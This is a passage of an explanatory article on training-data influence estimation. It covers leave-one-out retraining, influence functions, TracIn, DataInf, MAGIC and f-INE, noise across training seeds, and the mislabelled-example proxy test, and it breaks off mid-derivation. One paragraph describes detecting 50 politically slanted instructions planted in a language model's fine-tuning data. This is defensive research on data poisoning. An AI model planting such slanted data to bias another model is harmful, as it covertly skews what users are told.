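# Testing estimates of training-data influence without ground truth: mislabelled examples, same-class examples and their limits

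## What an influence score claims about a training example

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the data it was trained on. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, describes the aim as finding what effect each training example has on the model. For example, a company whose spam filter has started blocking invoices would want to know which of its labelled emails caused this. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also lists choosing better training data and paying the people who own it as uses.

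An attribution method assigns an influence score to each pair of a training example and a test item. These scores are hard to check because the true effect is almost never available. It takes too much computation to measure, and it changes from one training run to the next. Researchers therefore check scores against things they expect to go along with influence. For instance, they expect wrongly labelled examples to get extreme scores, or the most helpful examples for a picture of a cat to be other pictures of cats. How much such a check can show depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

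A training example is one item that a model learns from, usually an input with the right answer attached, such as an email and the label "spam". The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A straight line has two, and a large language model has billions. The loss measures how badly the model does on one example, and it is zero or close to it for a perfect answer. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss over the training examples small. Most models are trained step by step using the gradient, a list that gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A step against the gradient lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how long the step is. Retraining means running the search again on altered data.

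With those words in place, "what would the model have done without this example?" has an exact meaning. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked it in just that form. Delete the training example $z$, retrain, and see how far the loss $L$ on the test item $z'$ has moved:

$$\text{leave-one-out influence} = L(z', \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z', \hat\theta)$$

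Here $\hat\theta$ denotes the parameters after training on all the examples, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ denotes the parameters after training on all of them except $z$. A positive result means that removing $z$ raised the loss, so $z$ had been helping.

### Four points and a line

Suppose a model predicts $y$ as slope times $x$, so the slope is its only parameter, and the loss is the squared error. There are four training examples, (1, −1), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8). The last three fit a slope of 2 exactly. The first is mislabelled and should be (1, 2).

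The slope with the smallest total squared error is the sum of the products $xy$ divided by the sum of the squares $x^2$, which is 57/30, or 1.9. For a test item at $x = 5$ whose true value is 11, the model predicts 9.5, so the error is 1.5 and the loss, which is the squared error, is 2.25.

Removing the bad point changes the slope to 58/29 = 2, which raises the prediction to 10 and lowers the loss to 1. The leave-one-out influence of (1, −1) is therefore 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, meaning that the point increased the loss. Removing (4, 8) instead lowers the slope to 25/14, about 1.79. The prediction falls to 8.93 and the loss rises to 4.29, which gives an influence of +2.04. The clean point affects this prediction more than the corrupted one does because it is furthest from the origin and does the most to keep the slope high.

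Retraining this model takes one division, but a language model would need a full training run for every example in its corpus, so researchers estimate influence instead.

### Estimates that skip the retraining

The oldest estimate is the influence function, which Koh and Liang took from robust statistics. At the trained parameters the average gradient is zero, so the pulls of all the training examples cancel out. Give one example a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ and the balance breaks. The parameters then move until the resistance of the other examples cancels the extra pull. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, measures that resistance. Solving for the new balance gives a parameter shift of $-\varepsilon H^{-1} g_z$, where $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$. Multiplying by the test item's gradient $g_{z'}$ turns the shift into a change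 in test loss, and per unit of added weight this is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\,g_{z'}^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

Removing one of the $n$ examples takes away its weight of $1/n$ in the average, so the estimate of its leave-one-out influence is $-\mathcal{I}/n$. For the bad point on the line, the test gradient is −15, the training gradient is 5.8 and the Hessian is 15, so $\mathcal{I}$ is 5.8 and the estimate is −1.45. The true value is −1.25.

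The formula needs $H$ to have an inverse, and the derivation needs a loss that curves upward in every direction. Neural networks usually fail both conditions. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, a method for computing influence cheaply on large fine-tuned models, replace the Hessian with an average of $n$ gradient products. They point out that such a matrix cannot be inverted at all when the parameters outnumber the examples. The usual repair is damping, a small constant $\lambda$ added along the diagonal:

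$$\mathcal{I}_\lambda(z, z') = -\,g_{z'}^{\top} (H + \lambda I)^{-1} g_z$$

In the line example, a damping of 5 would turn the 15 into 20, shrinking every score by a quarter and leaving their order unchanged. In a model with millions of parameters, damping has little effect in steep directions but determines the result in flat ones, where the undamped formula predicts enormous shifts. Damping also changes what the formula estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that influence functions tracked leave-one-out retraining well for logistic regression, a simple classifier, but poorly for neural networks. The network scores instead tracked the effect of removing an example while holding the model's predictions close to what they already were.

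TracIn starts from the training run that actually happened. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, define the ideal quantity as the total drop in test loss over just those steps that used the example $z$. Summed over all the training examples, these drops add up exactly to the fall in test loss between the start and end of training. Nobody can afford to replay every step, so the practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints, copies of the parameters $\theta_i$ stored along the way, each with its learning rate $\eta_i$:

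$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla L(z, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(z', \theta_i)$$

TracIn approximates how much the training steps that used an example changed the loss on a test example. This can differ greatly from leave-one-out influence, which is how much the loss would change if the model were retrained without the example. If a dataset holds two copies of an email, deleting one changes almost nothing, so leave-one-out influence is near zero for both, but TracIn still counts the steps that used each copy.

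Two simpler scores keep only the gradients at the end of training:

$$\text{gradient dot product} = g_{z'} \cdot g_z \qquad\qquad \text{gradient cosine} = \frac{g_{z'} \cdot g_z}{\lVert g_{z'} \rVert \, \lVert g_z \rVert}$$

The dot product approximates the drop in test loss from one more small training step on $z$. Replacing the Hessian in the influence function with the identity matrix gives the same dot product, apart from the sign, and Kwon and colleagues call it "Hessian-free". The cosine divides out the lengths of both gradients, so it approximates only the direction of the effect on test loss. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, treat both as measures of similarity between examples, which is a weaker claim than influence. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale all their scores to unit length because a few outlying examples with huge gradients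 would otherwise dominate the ranking.

The table gives every score for the four points, with signs chosen so that a positive number means the example helped. TracIn uses two checkpoints, one from when the slope had reached 1 and one from the end of training, with both learning rates set to 1.

| Training point | Leave-one-out (true) | Influence function | TracIn | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
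|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | −1.25 | −1.45 | −327 | −87 | −1 |
| (2, 4) | +0.24 | +0.20 | +492 | +12 | +1 |
| (3, 6) | +0.69 | +0.45 | +1,107 | +27 | +1 |
| (4, 8) | +2.04 | +0.80 | +1,968 | +48 | +1 |

All the estimates get the signs right, but the influence function and the dot product rank the corrupted point first by size, while retraining ranks (4, 8) first by a wide margin. The influence function goes wrong because it uses the resistance of all four points, including the one being removed, and (4, 8) supplies more than half of it. In a dataset of thousands, each example's share is usually tiny, so this error mostly disappears. Koh and Liang found a close match between predicted and actual changes for logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. TracIn ranks (4, 8) first, but only because of the early checkpoint, when the slope was still far too low and every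 clean point was pulling hard on it.

A one-parameter model also cannot show a larger disagreement between scores. Its Hessian is a single number, so the influence function and the dot product must rank the points the same way. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier with thousands of parameters on pictures of clothing. The ranking from one extra training step had almost no correlation with the ranking from the inverse Hessian. They could compute the effects almost exactly, so approximation error cannot explain the difference. The first score describes the effect of one more step and the second describes the effect of fully readjusting the parameters, so a disagreement between two methods does not by itself show that either has failed.

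### Which sign means what

The leave-one-out number describes what happens when an example is removed, and it is positive when the example helped. The influence function, as Koh and Liang define it, has the opposite sign because it describes what happens when an example gains weight. Under their convention, the corrupted point scores +5.8 and (4, 8) scores −3.2. Both conventions are sound. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines both, with a factor of −1/n for leaving a sample out and +1/n for adding one in.

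The sign convention for influence scores varies between papers, and sometimes within one. Koh and Liang define the score so that helpful examples are negative, but their case studies reverse the sign, so the most helpful images are the "most positive". Sindlinger and colleagues leave out the minus sign and explain why in a footnote. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), on diffusion models, gives the formula only "up to sign and dataset-size conventions". Li and colleagues had to flip the signs of some existing methods before they could compare them.

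Two papers that use the proxy tests give the sign of the score opposite meanings, and this is the conflict that matters most for those tests. Kwon and colleagues keep the original sign, so a negative score means that the example lowers the test loss. They therefore expect training examples of the test item's own class to have negative scores. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, study models that add up many small decision trees. They follow TracIn, where a positive score means a lower loss, so a "very negatively-influential" example is harmful and may be an outlier or a labelling mistake. Under Kwon and colleagues' convention, the same phrase would describe one of the most helpful examples.

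The words "helpful" and "harmful", which Koh and Liang also use, avoid confusion over the sign of the score. Including a helpful example in training lowers the loss on the test item, and including a harmful one raises it.

However, a helpful example can still be a bad one. The loss measures distance from the test item's label, so if that label is wrong, a helpful example pushes the model towards the mistake. Pruthi and colleagues chose the more neutral "proponents" and "opponents" with this in mind. An example can also be helpful to itself, as measured by self-influence, its influence on its own loss. Including the corrupted point (1, −1) lowers its own loss from 9 to 8.41 but harms the prediction at $x = 5$. By exact retraining, the size of its self-influence is 0.59, and that of the clean point (4, 8) is 0.57. The influence function estimates them at 0.56 and 0.17. On this small dataset,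 the estimate therefore singles out the bad label far more sharply than exact retraining does, but only because it underestimates the clean point's self-influence.

### Why DataInf fell back on proxies

With four points, anyone can compare the estimates with the true column. Kwon and colleagues had no such column for the models they cared about, including Llama-2-13B-chat, a language model with 13 billion parameters. The nearest they came to a direct check was on RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model for which they could compute the damped influence function in full. They used sentence pairs labelled as paraphrases or not, with a fifth of the labels flipped. DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with those from the full formula, compared with 0.50 for the gradient dot product. These correlations measure agreement with another estimate, not with the results of retraining, and even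 this comparison required too much computation for the larger models.

The DataInf paper concludes that the literature has "not many quantitative evaluation metrics for the utility of influence scores", and calls this a limitation of its own evaluation. It tries to address this with two proxies, and DataInf did well on both. The first assumes that mislabelled examples raise the test loss, so a good method should give them more harmful scores than clean ones. The second assumes that examples of the test item's own class influence it more than examples of other classes do, so a good method should place them at the helpful end of the ranking.

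## Why the true influence of an example is not available

Kwon and colleagues had no true values to compare with DataInf's scores, most obviously because the retraining needed to measure them would take too much computation. Even for networks small enough to retrain thousands of times, the measured influence of an example changes from one training run to the next, and researchers disagree about which kind of removal should define the true influence.

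### One retraining per example

A training run produces one model from one dataset. Finding out what model would have resulted without one of the emails takes a second run that leaves it out. Comparing the two models shows that email's influence on every test item, but not the influence of any other training email. Measuring the influence of every example in a dataset of $n$ examples therefore takes $n + 1$ runs, one on the full dataset and one for each deletion.

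For 1,000 examples and a network that trains in a minute, this takes 1,001 minutes, or about 17 hours. Repeating it with 20 different random starts takes 20,020 runs, or about two weeks. If the network takes a day to train, the single version takes almost three years and the repeated version takes about 55 years.

Researchers usually reduce the computation by checking only a few cases. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, note that Koh and Liang compared their estimates with retraining for a single test item, and that a later paper did so for ten. Researchers can also start the retraining from the finished model instead of from scratch, which is called a warm start. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, retrained their larger networks this way for 6% of the original number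 of steps, and only for the 40 training examples with the highest scores. A warm start gives the true leave-one-out influence only if this short extra training produces the same model as retraining from scratch.

### The answer changes with the seed

Training a neural network involves chance, because the parameters start at random values and the program shuffles the examples into small batches, each of which produces one step. A number called the seed fixes these choices. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) examined whether leave-one-out influence stays the same when the seed changes. The study trained small image classifiers on two easy tasks. The first was to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with 1,000 training images from the MNIST collection of digits. The second was to tell the letter A from B, with about 800 images from a similar collection called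 CoMNIST. The classifiers got between 95% and 100% of the test images right.

For each of 200 test images, K and Søgaard measured the influence of every training image by retraining without it from the same starting parameters. They repeated this with four different sets of starting parameters and compared the scores for each of the six pairs of sets. The average Pearson correlation was 0.043 for the digits and 0.008 for the letters, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Of the images in the most influential tenth under one set of starting parameters, 19% (digits) and 12% (letters) were also in the top tenth under another, compared with 10% expected by chance. When they kept the starting parameters the same and changed only the order of the data, the correlation was still only 0.112 for the digits and 0.004 for the letters.

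This is probably partly because the tasks are easy. When a classifier is nearly perfect, removing one of its 1,000 training digits changes the loss very little, and most of that change is due to chance. So the experiment does not rule out repeatable influence when a single example matters a lot.

Several of the estimates that take little compute were far more repeatable than the quantity they are supposed to estimate. On the digits, the correlation between seeds was 0.955 for gradient cosine and 0.782 for TracIn. Repeatability doesn't show that an estimate is accurate, since a score that compared only the pixels of two images and ignored the model would be perfectly repeatable. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern for gradient cosine and call it overconfident.

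Their own study treats the influence of one image on another as a random quantity with a mean and a spread. They used 150 training images of digits from three classes and, separately, 500 small photographs from CIFAR-10. In the main experiment, they trained from ten random starts on the full dataset and from ten with each image removed in turn, keeping the last five checkpoints of every run. The 150 digits alone required 1,510 training runs. The spread of the true influence was often larger than its average size.

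They then calculated a p-value for each pair of images, which is the probability of seeing an average effect at least this far from zero if the training image had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. The average over all pairs was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. When they fixed the starting parameters and varied only the batches, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. The average p-value also rose with the size of the model. For a vision transformer, a larger network of which they trained only a small add-on, it was 0.786 on the digits even with the starting parameters fixed.

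These figures probably understate the noise. The calculation compares each of the 50 saved models trained with the image to each of the 50 trained without it, and counts all 2,500 comparisons as separate measurements, although the models come from only 20 training runs.

Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs of images with a clear and repeatable influence in most of their experiments, and they recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs. Finding them by retraining takes as much computation as the original study. It may be possible to find them with less computation, because in the digit experiment the spread of the influence function and the gradient dot product across seeds followed the spread of the true influence fairly well, although their averages did not follow the true averages at all.

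### Averaging over seeds and testing against noise

No attribution method can remove this variation by being cleverer. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, a paper on an attribution method of that name, show why by splitting the prediction error in two. Let $f$ be the test loss after training on some chosen dataset, which varies with the seed, and let $\hat f$ be a method's prediction of it. Then

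$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over seeds. A better method can shrink the first term to zero. The second is the variation between runs on identical data, and it stays the same whatever the method predicts.

K and Søgaard propose using expected influence instead, the mean of an example's influence over many models that differ in starting parameters and data order. To test whether it is stable, they calculated it from two separate sets of 20 models. For leave-one-out influence on the digits, the correlation between the two sets was 0.595, compared with 0.238 between single models. On the letters, it was 0.007, compared with 0.004. The digits result is weaker than it looks, because the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.130. A few images with large effects probably account for most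 of the 0.595.

The failure on the letters might mean that 20 models were too few. If the noise in different runs is independent, then by a standard formula from psychological testing, raising the correlation from 0.004 between single runs to 0.9 between averages of runs would take about 2,200 runs per deleted image, or nearly 1.8 million training runs for 800 images. But 0.004 is so close to zero that there may be no consistent effect to measure.

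An average also doesn't show how much the effect of removing an example varies between training runs, which can matter when deciding what to delete. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two suspect training items. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only one time in ten, so the average effect is the same. A team that will retrain once should delete the first item, while a team that will train many models and keep the best should delete the second.

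Panda and colleagues therefore define influence as a test against training noise. Imagine two piles of models, one trained with the example and one without it. If someone who sees only the test loss can easily tell which pile a model came from, the example is influential. There are two ways to be wrong, which are mistaking a model trained with the example for one trained without it (with probability $\alpha$) and the reverse (with probability $\beta$). Making one error rarer makes the other more common, so in general the answer is a curve rather than a number, and two examples' curves can cross. But training consists of a great many similar small steps, and Panda and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions the curve approaches the one for two bell curves of equal width. A single number, the distance between their centres, then describes it:

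$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The larger $|\mu|$ is, the easier it is to tell the two piles apart.

Comparing models trained with and without the example would take hundreds of retrainings, so the f-INE algorithm uses a single training run plus an auxiliary model. At intervals during training, it computes the gradient dot product between the test item and a random batch that includes the example, then does the same for a batch without it. It subtracts the corresponding signal from the auxiliary model to remove trends the measurements share. It then computes $\mu$ at every threshold for separating the two sets of values and reports the one with the largest absolute value.

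Panda and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, by adding 50 instructions with answers slanted against Joe Biden to an otherwise clean training set. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the slanted instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a relative of TracIn that averages gradient cosines over checkpoints. Relative to their size, f-INE's scores over the whole dataset also varied 64% less than LESS's between three training runs.

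This shows that f-INE scores are fairly repeatable and useful for finding planted text, but not that they match the definition, which concerns models retrained with and without the example. The algorithm never removes the example from training and compares only gradients. It also relies heavily on extreme values. One subtly slanted story about Biden's childhood scored 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS, and the difference came from a long tail of unusual checkpoints that was not visible in the average.

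### Two copies and four answers

So far "influence" has meant the effect of removing one example. Other definitions are just as reasonable, and they can give completely different results even without noise.

Suppose a model predicts $y$ as slope times $x$, and its slope starts at 0. The training data are two copies of (4, 8) and the point (0, 0), which any slope fits. One step on either copy, with a learning rate of 1/32, moves the slope to 2. The loss on a test item at $x = 5$ with true value 10 then falls from 100 to 0.

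If we remove one copy and retrain, the other copy still brings the slope to 2 and the loss stays at 0, so each copy has a leave-one-out influence of zero. But if we remove both, the slope stays at 0 and the loss is 100, so everything the model learned came from the pair.

| Definition of influence | Copy used first | Copy used second |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one copy and retrain | 0 | 0 |
| Remove both copies and retrain | 100 for the pair | 100 for the pair |
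| Shapley value | 50 | 50 |
| Credit for each step of the run | 100 | 0 |

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages the effect of adding an example over every possible order of the examples. If the training set contains two copies of an example, and whichever comes first lowers the loss by 100 while the other has no effect, each copy has a Shapley value of 50. TracIn's ideal quantity instead credits each training step with the drop in loss it caused, so the copy that training happened to use first gets all 100.

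K and Søgaard make the same point with a drawing of two classes, in which two triangles sit close together near the boundary. Removing one triangle hardly moves the boundary, but removing both changes it completely. They conclude that calling the triangles uninfluential is misleading, which is part of their case against treating leave-one-out influence as the gold standard. The zeros in the table are still correct for the effect of deleting one copy, but it is misleading to read them as a list of data the model doesn't need.

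The Shapley value avoids the zeros, but computing it exactly takes one training run for every possible subset of the data, as Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bergson*, which describes an open-source library of attribution methods. Three examples have 8 subsets, and for 1,000 examples the number of subsets is 302 digits long. The methods in the library instead estimate the effect of each example alone and assume that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the single effects. For the two copies, that sum is 0, but the true effect of removing both is 100.

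### The dispute over influence functions

Influence functions became the main test of whether estimates that need little compute can replace retraining. Basu and colleagues compared them with warm-start retraining on networks of increasing size. The correlation was 0.95 for the test image with the highest loss on a network with 2,600 parameters trained on handwritten digits, but only 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small during training, often made a large difference. Without it, the correlation for the small network fell to 0.41.

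The pattern varied across networks and datasets. On CIFAR-10 photographs, several deep networks had correlations above 0.6, and some did better without weight decay. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images fell below 0.15. Basu and colleagues concluded that influence functions are fragile in deep learning.

One of their own checks suggests that the retraining was also at fault. They trained the ImageNet model for two more passes over all the data, removing nothing, and the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Their warm-start retraining also ran for two extra passes, so any effect of deleting one of 1.2 million images was mixed with changes of this size.

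In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) criticised the testing procedure. They repeated one of Basu and colleagues' experiments, on a dataset of 150 iris flowers, 50 times for each network. The network's width and depth had no statistically significant effect on the accuracy of the influence estimates, whereas Basu and colleagues had reported a clear decline. Epifano and colleagues also objected to rank correlation as a measure, showing that it can be about 0.85 both when the estimates follow the true changes closely and when the two differ widely.

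Their other objection is to the warm start. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on the iris data but jumped around on MNIST. They take the jumps to mean that the model had moved away from the solution it started from, so the "true" change was no longer the effect of one deletion. They add that each example's weight in the average loss is only 1/150 for the iris data and 1/60,000 for the full MNIST set, so the effect of deleting one is very small and hard to detect.

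Epifano and colleagues' repetition of the iris experiment gives a more convincing result than the original. But they also found that agreement between influence functions and retraining dropped sharply as networks grew on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the iris result doesn't show that influence functions work for large networks. They argue, fairly, that faulty tests cannot show influence functions to be wrong, but such tests cannot show them to be right either.

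Bae and colleagues offered an explanation that accounts for much of this. They divided the gap between the influence function and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from scratch, while the influence function describes a small move from the finished model. A network has many good solutions, and a fresh run may reach a different one.
- Damping acts as a penalty on moving far from the current parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
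- The formula assumes that training has fully finished. It usually hasn't, so retraining also captures the effect of further training.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Software only approximates the multiplication by the inverse Hessian.

The first three parts accounted for most of the gap in all their experiments. In most networks the last two, which are the actual errors of calculation, were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues therefore propose judging influence functions by what they do track, removal with the predictions held close to their old values, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. To get this quantity for an example $z$, one starts from the trained parameters $\theta^s$ and looks for the parameters that minimise

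$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta)$$

The term with the Bregman divergence $D$ penalises changes in the model's predictions $f$ on the training data. For squared error, $D$ is the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The middle term penalises changes in the parameters, and the damping constant $\lambda$ sets its strength. The last term removes the example's contribution to the loss. On the four-point line with no damping, removing the bad point this way gives a slope of 2, the same as retraining, because a line has only one best slope. In a neural network, this method and retraining can give very different results.

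Later work has largely adopted this target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it for language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as the fix for the original formula's poor performance. *Steering by Influence* (2026) calls the damped formula the exact influence for this quantity. That is true for a tiny change in an example's weight, but for a full removal the formula is still a linear approximation.

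Changing the target gives researchers something definite to check their calculations against, which Bae and colleagues see as its main benefit. They also argue that the new target suits many of the original purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. But if the company with the spam filter plans to retrain from scratch, it still has no answer, because ordinary retraining doesn't keep the new filter close to the old one.

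### Influence within one fixed run

Another way to deal with the noise is to measure an example's influence on one particular training run. A second run leaves out the example but is otherwise identical, with the same starting parameters and batch order. Chance then plays no part, so the change in loss is a definite number. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, call this change trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence and credit the idea to Hara and colleagues, who introduced it in 2019.

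If training uses the example $z$ at step $t$ and ends after $T$ steps, the effect of leaving it out of that step is approximately

$$L(z', \theta'_T) - L(z', \theta_T) \;\approx\; \eta_t\, \nabla L(z', \theta_T)^{\top} \Big[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\Big] \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

where $\theta'_T$ are the final parameters without the example and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the batch at step $k$. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the push that the example gave the parameters. Each later step then multiplies this push by a factor that shows how much of it survives, and the result meets the gradient of the test item. In the example with two copies, the Hessian for the second step is 32 and the learning rate is 1/32, so the factor is 1 − 1 = 0. The second copy completely erases the effect of the first.

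Wang and colleagues also find that, in general, later examples reduce the influence of similar earlier ones. An ordinary influence function depends only on the final model, so it gives identical examples identical scores wherever they appeared in training. To make their formula practical to compute, they use a compact summary of each example's lasting effect, called a data value embedding. They checked it on a small digit classifier by retraining with the batch order held fixed. The embedding's scores had a high rank correlation with the true changes, while the influence function's scores had a very weak one. The derivation covers plain gradient descent but not Adam, the optimiser that most language models use.

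The MAGIC method of Ilyas and Engstrom computes run-specific influence with far less approximation. It gives each training example a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and treats the entire training run as one long calculation that turns weights into a test loss $f(w)$. Working backwards through every step, it finds the exact rate at which the loss would change with each weight. Setting a weight to 0 removes the example, so the predicted loss after a deletion is

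$$\hat f(w) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i - 1)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ means that every weight is 1. The list of rates is called a metagradient. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains, one metagradient gives predictions for every possible subset of the training data at once, but each test item needs its own.

MAGIC predicts the effect of removing training data much more accurately than earlier methods. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of a CIFAR-10 classifier's training data and retrained it. MAGIC's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the other methods did no better than guessing. Quirke and colleagues wrote their own version of MAGIC and tested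 it on GPT-2, an older language model, against 400 retrained copies. It scored 0.983, and the next best method, which uses only a few checkpoints, scored 0.387.

MAGIC needs a training procedure in which small changes to the weights have smoothly varying effects. Many standard procedures lack this property and must be adjusted first. Near-duplicates are also a problem for MAGIC. In the two-copy example, both exact rates are zero, because slightly reducing the first copy's weight makes the second copy's step slightly longer. The formula therefore predicts that removing both copies will not change the loss, but the loss actually rises to 100. Removing random 1% subsets would rarely expose this error, since a given pair would be removed together only about once in 10,000 draws.

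A run-specific answer gives the example's effect on a model that already exists, which is what someone investigating a particular failure wants, but someone planning to train a new model needs the average effect over seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging MAGIC's results over many seeds would provide this, though it requires a training run and a metagradient for each seed.

### What is missing and what is only expensive

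Leave-one-out influence in a fixed run is well defined. Anyone with the data, code, seed and enough computing time can find it by retraining without the example, and MAGIC has greatly reduced the computation needed to estimate it well. The average over seeds is also well defined but takes more computation. For both quantities, the only obstacle to getting the ground truth is the amount of computation. The exact Shapley value is well defined too, but computing it will never be feasible for any realistic dataset.

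Some of what people want from an influence score doesn't exist, however much computing time is available. Deleting one copy of a duplicated example can have a different effect from deleting two, so no single influence covers both. When an example's effect is small compared with the noise, whether it helps or hurts can change from run to run, even if its average effect is slightly above or below zero. More computing time would allow a more precise estimate of that average, but it wouldn't make the next training run more predictable.

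In other cases the true influence exists but outsiders cannot compute it. Quirke and colleagues point out that the developers of Llama and Qwen, two families of openly available language models, released only the final parameters. Without the intermediate checkpoints, outsiders cannot apply MAGIC to the original training, only to further training (fine-tuning) that they carry out themselves.

Kwon and colleagues tested DataInf on fine-tuned models. They had the data and could in principle have retrained without each example, so the obstacle was mostly the amount of computation, though they would still have had to choose between one seed and many. Bae and colleagues report that researchers have usually responded to the poor match between influence functions and retraining by corrupting some training examples on purpose and counting how many the scores recover.

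## The mislabelled-example test: procedure and results

Researchers who corrupt labels on purpose know which examples are mislabelled, but they don't know the true influence of any example. The test therefore assumes that mislabelled examples have extreme influence.

### From flipped labels to a number

The experimenter starts with a dataset whose labels are mostly right and assigns wrong labels to a known share of the examples, usually 10% or 20%. They train a model on the corrupted data, compute a score for every training example and sort the examples by score. They then go down the ranking, as a person checking the data would, and count how many of the flipped labels are in the top k per cent.

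Suppose the company with the spam filter has 1,000 labelled emails and flips 100 of the labels. If the top 200 emails in the ranking include 80 of the flipped ones, the method has found 80% of the errors in the first 20% of the data. Checking 200 emails at random would find about 20, and a perfect ranking would put all 100 first. The share of flipped labels affects these figures. Checking a tenth of the data can find every error if 10% of the labels are wrong, but at most half of them if 20% are wrong.

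Some papers report the AUC instead. Suppose a method ranks five emails in the order flipped, clean, flipped, clean, clean. The flipped email ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs of a flipped and a clean email, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC doesn't depend on the share of flipped labels or on a choice of k. However, it counts a mistake at the bottom of the ranking as heavily as one at the top, even though a person checking the data would only look at the top.

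Papers also differ in how they choose the wrong labels. When a task has more than two classes, the experimenter can pick a wrong label at random or a plausible one. Pruthi and colleagues first trained a model on correct data, then changed 10% of the labels to whichever wrong class that model rated highest. This imitates real errors better than random choice does, since people are more likely to label a blurry cat as a dog than as a ship.

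### Helpful to itself and harmful to others

There are two versions of the test, and they use different scores to rank the examples.

One version ranks the examples by self-influence. A correctly labelled invoice has many similar invoices in the training data, so the filter would handle it well even without having seen it. An invoice mislabelled as spam has hardly anything else in the data to support its label. Without it, the filter would be much less likely to call it spam, so the loss on that wrong label would rise sharply. Pruthi and colleagues therefore expect mislabelled examples to be strong "proponents" of themselves. Koh and Liang chose self-influence because it needs no test data.

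The other version ranks the training examples by how much they raise the average loss on held-out data. The invoice labelled as spam makes the filter more likely to block other invoices, so it should rank as harmful. Kwon and colleagues use this version, which needs a separate set of examples whose labels the experimenter trusts.

The mislabelled invoice should therefore be very helpful to itself (a large negative score) and harmful to other invoices (positive scores). This is why researchers who report that mislabelled examples have "high influence" need to say what those examples influence. The signs here follow Koh and Liang's convention, which Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) also use in their review, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*.

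The choice of version also limits which scores a researcher can test. The self-influence version can't test the gradient cosine, because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1 and every example would tie. With the influence function, every example is helpful to itself as long as the loss curves upward in every direction (a positive definite Hessian), so only the size of the self-influence matters.

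### Why a wrong label gives a large gradient

A linear softmax classifier is simple enough to show where these expectations come from. It gives each class $k$ a score $s_k = w_k \cdot x$, where $x$ is the list of numbers describing the input and $w_k$ holds that class's parameters. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class $c$, which works out as

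$$L = -\log p_c = -s_c + \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

When a score $s_k$ goes up, the second term rises at the rate $p_k$. If $k$ is the labelled class, the first term also falls at the rate 1. The loss therefore changes at the rate $p_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The list of these differences is the residual $r$. Since $s_k$ changes with $w_k$ at the rate $x$, the gradient for each class is

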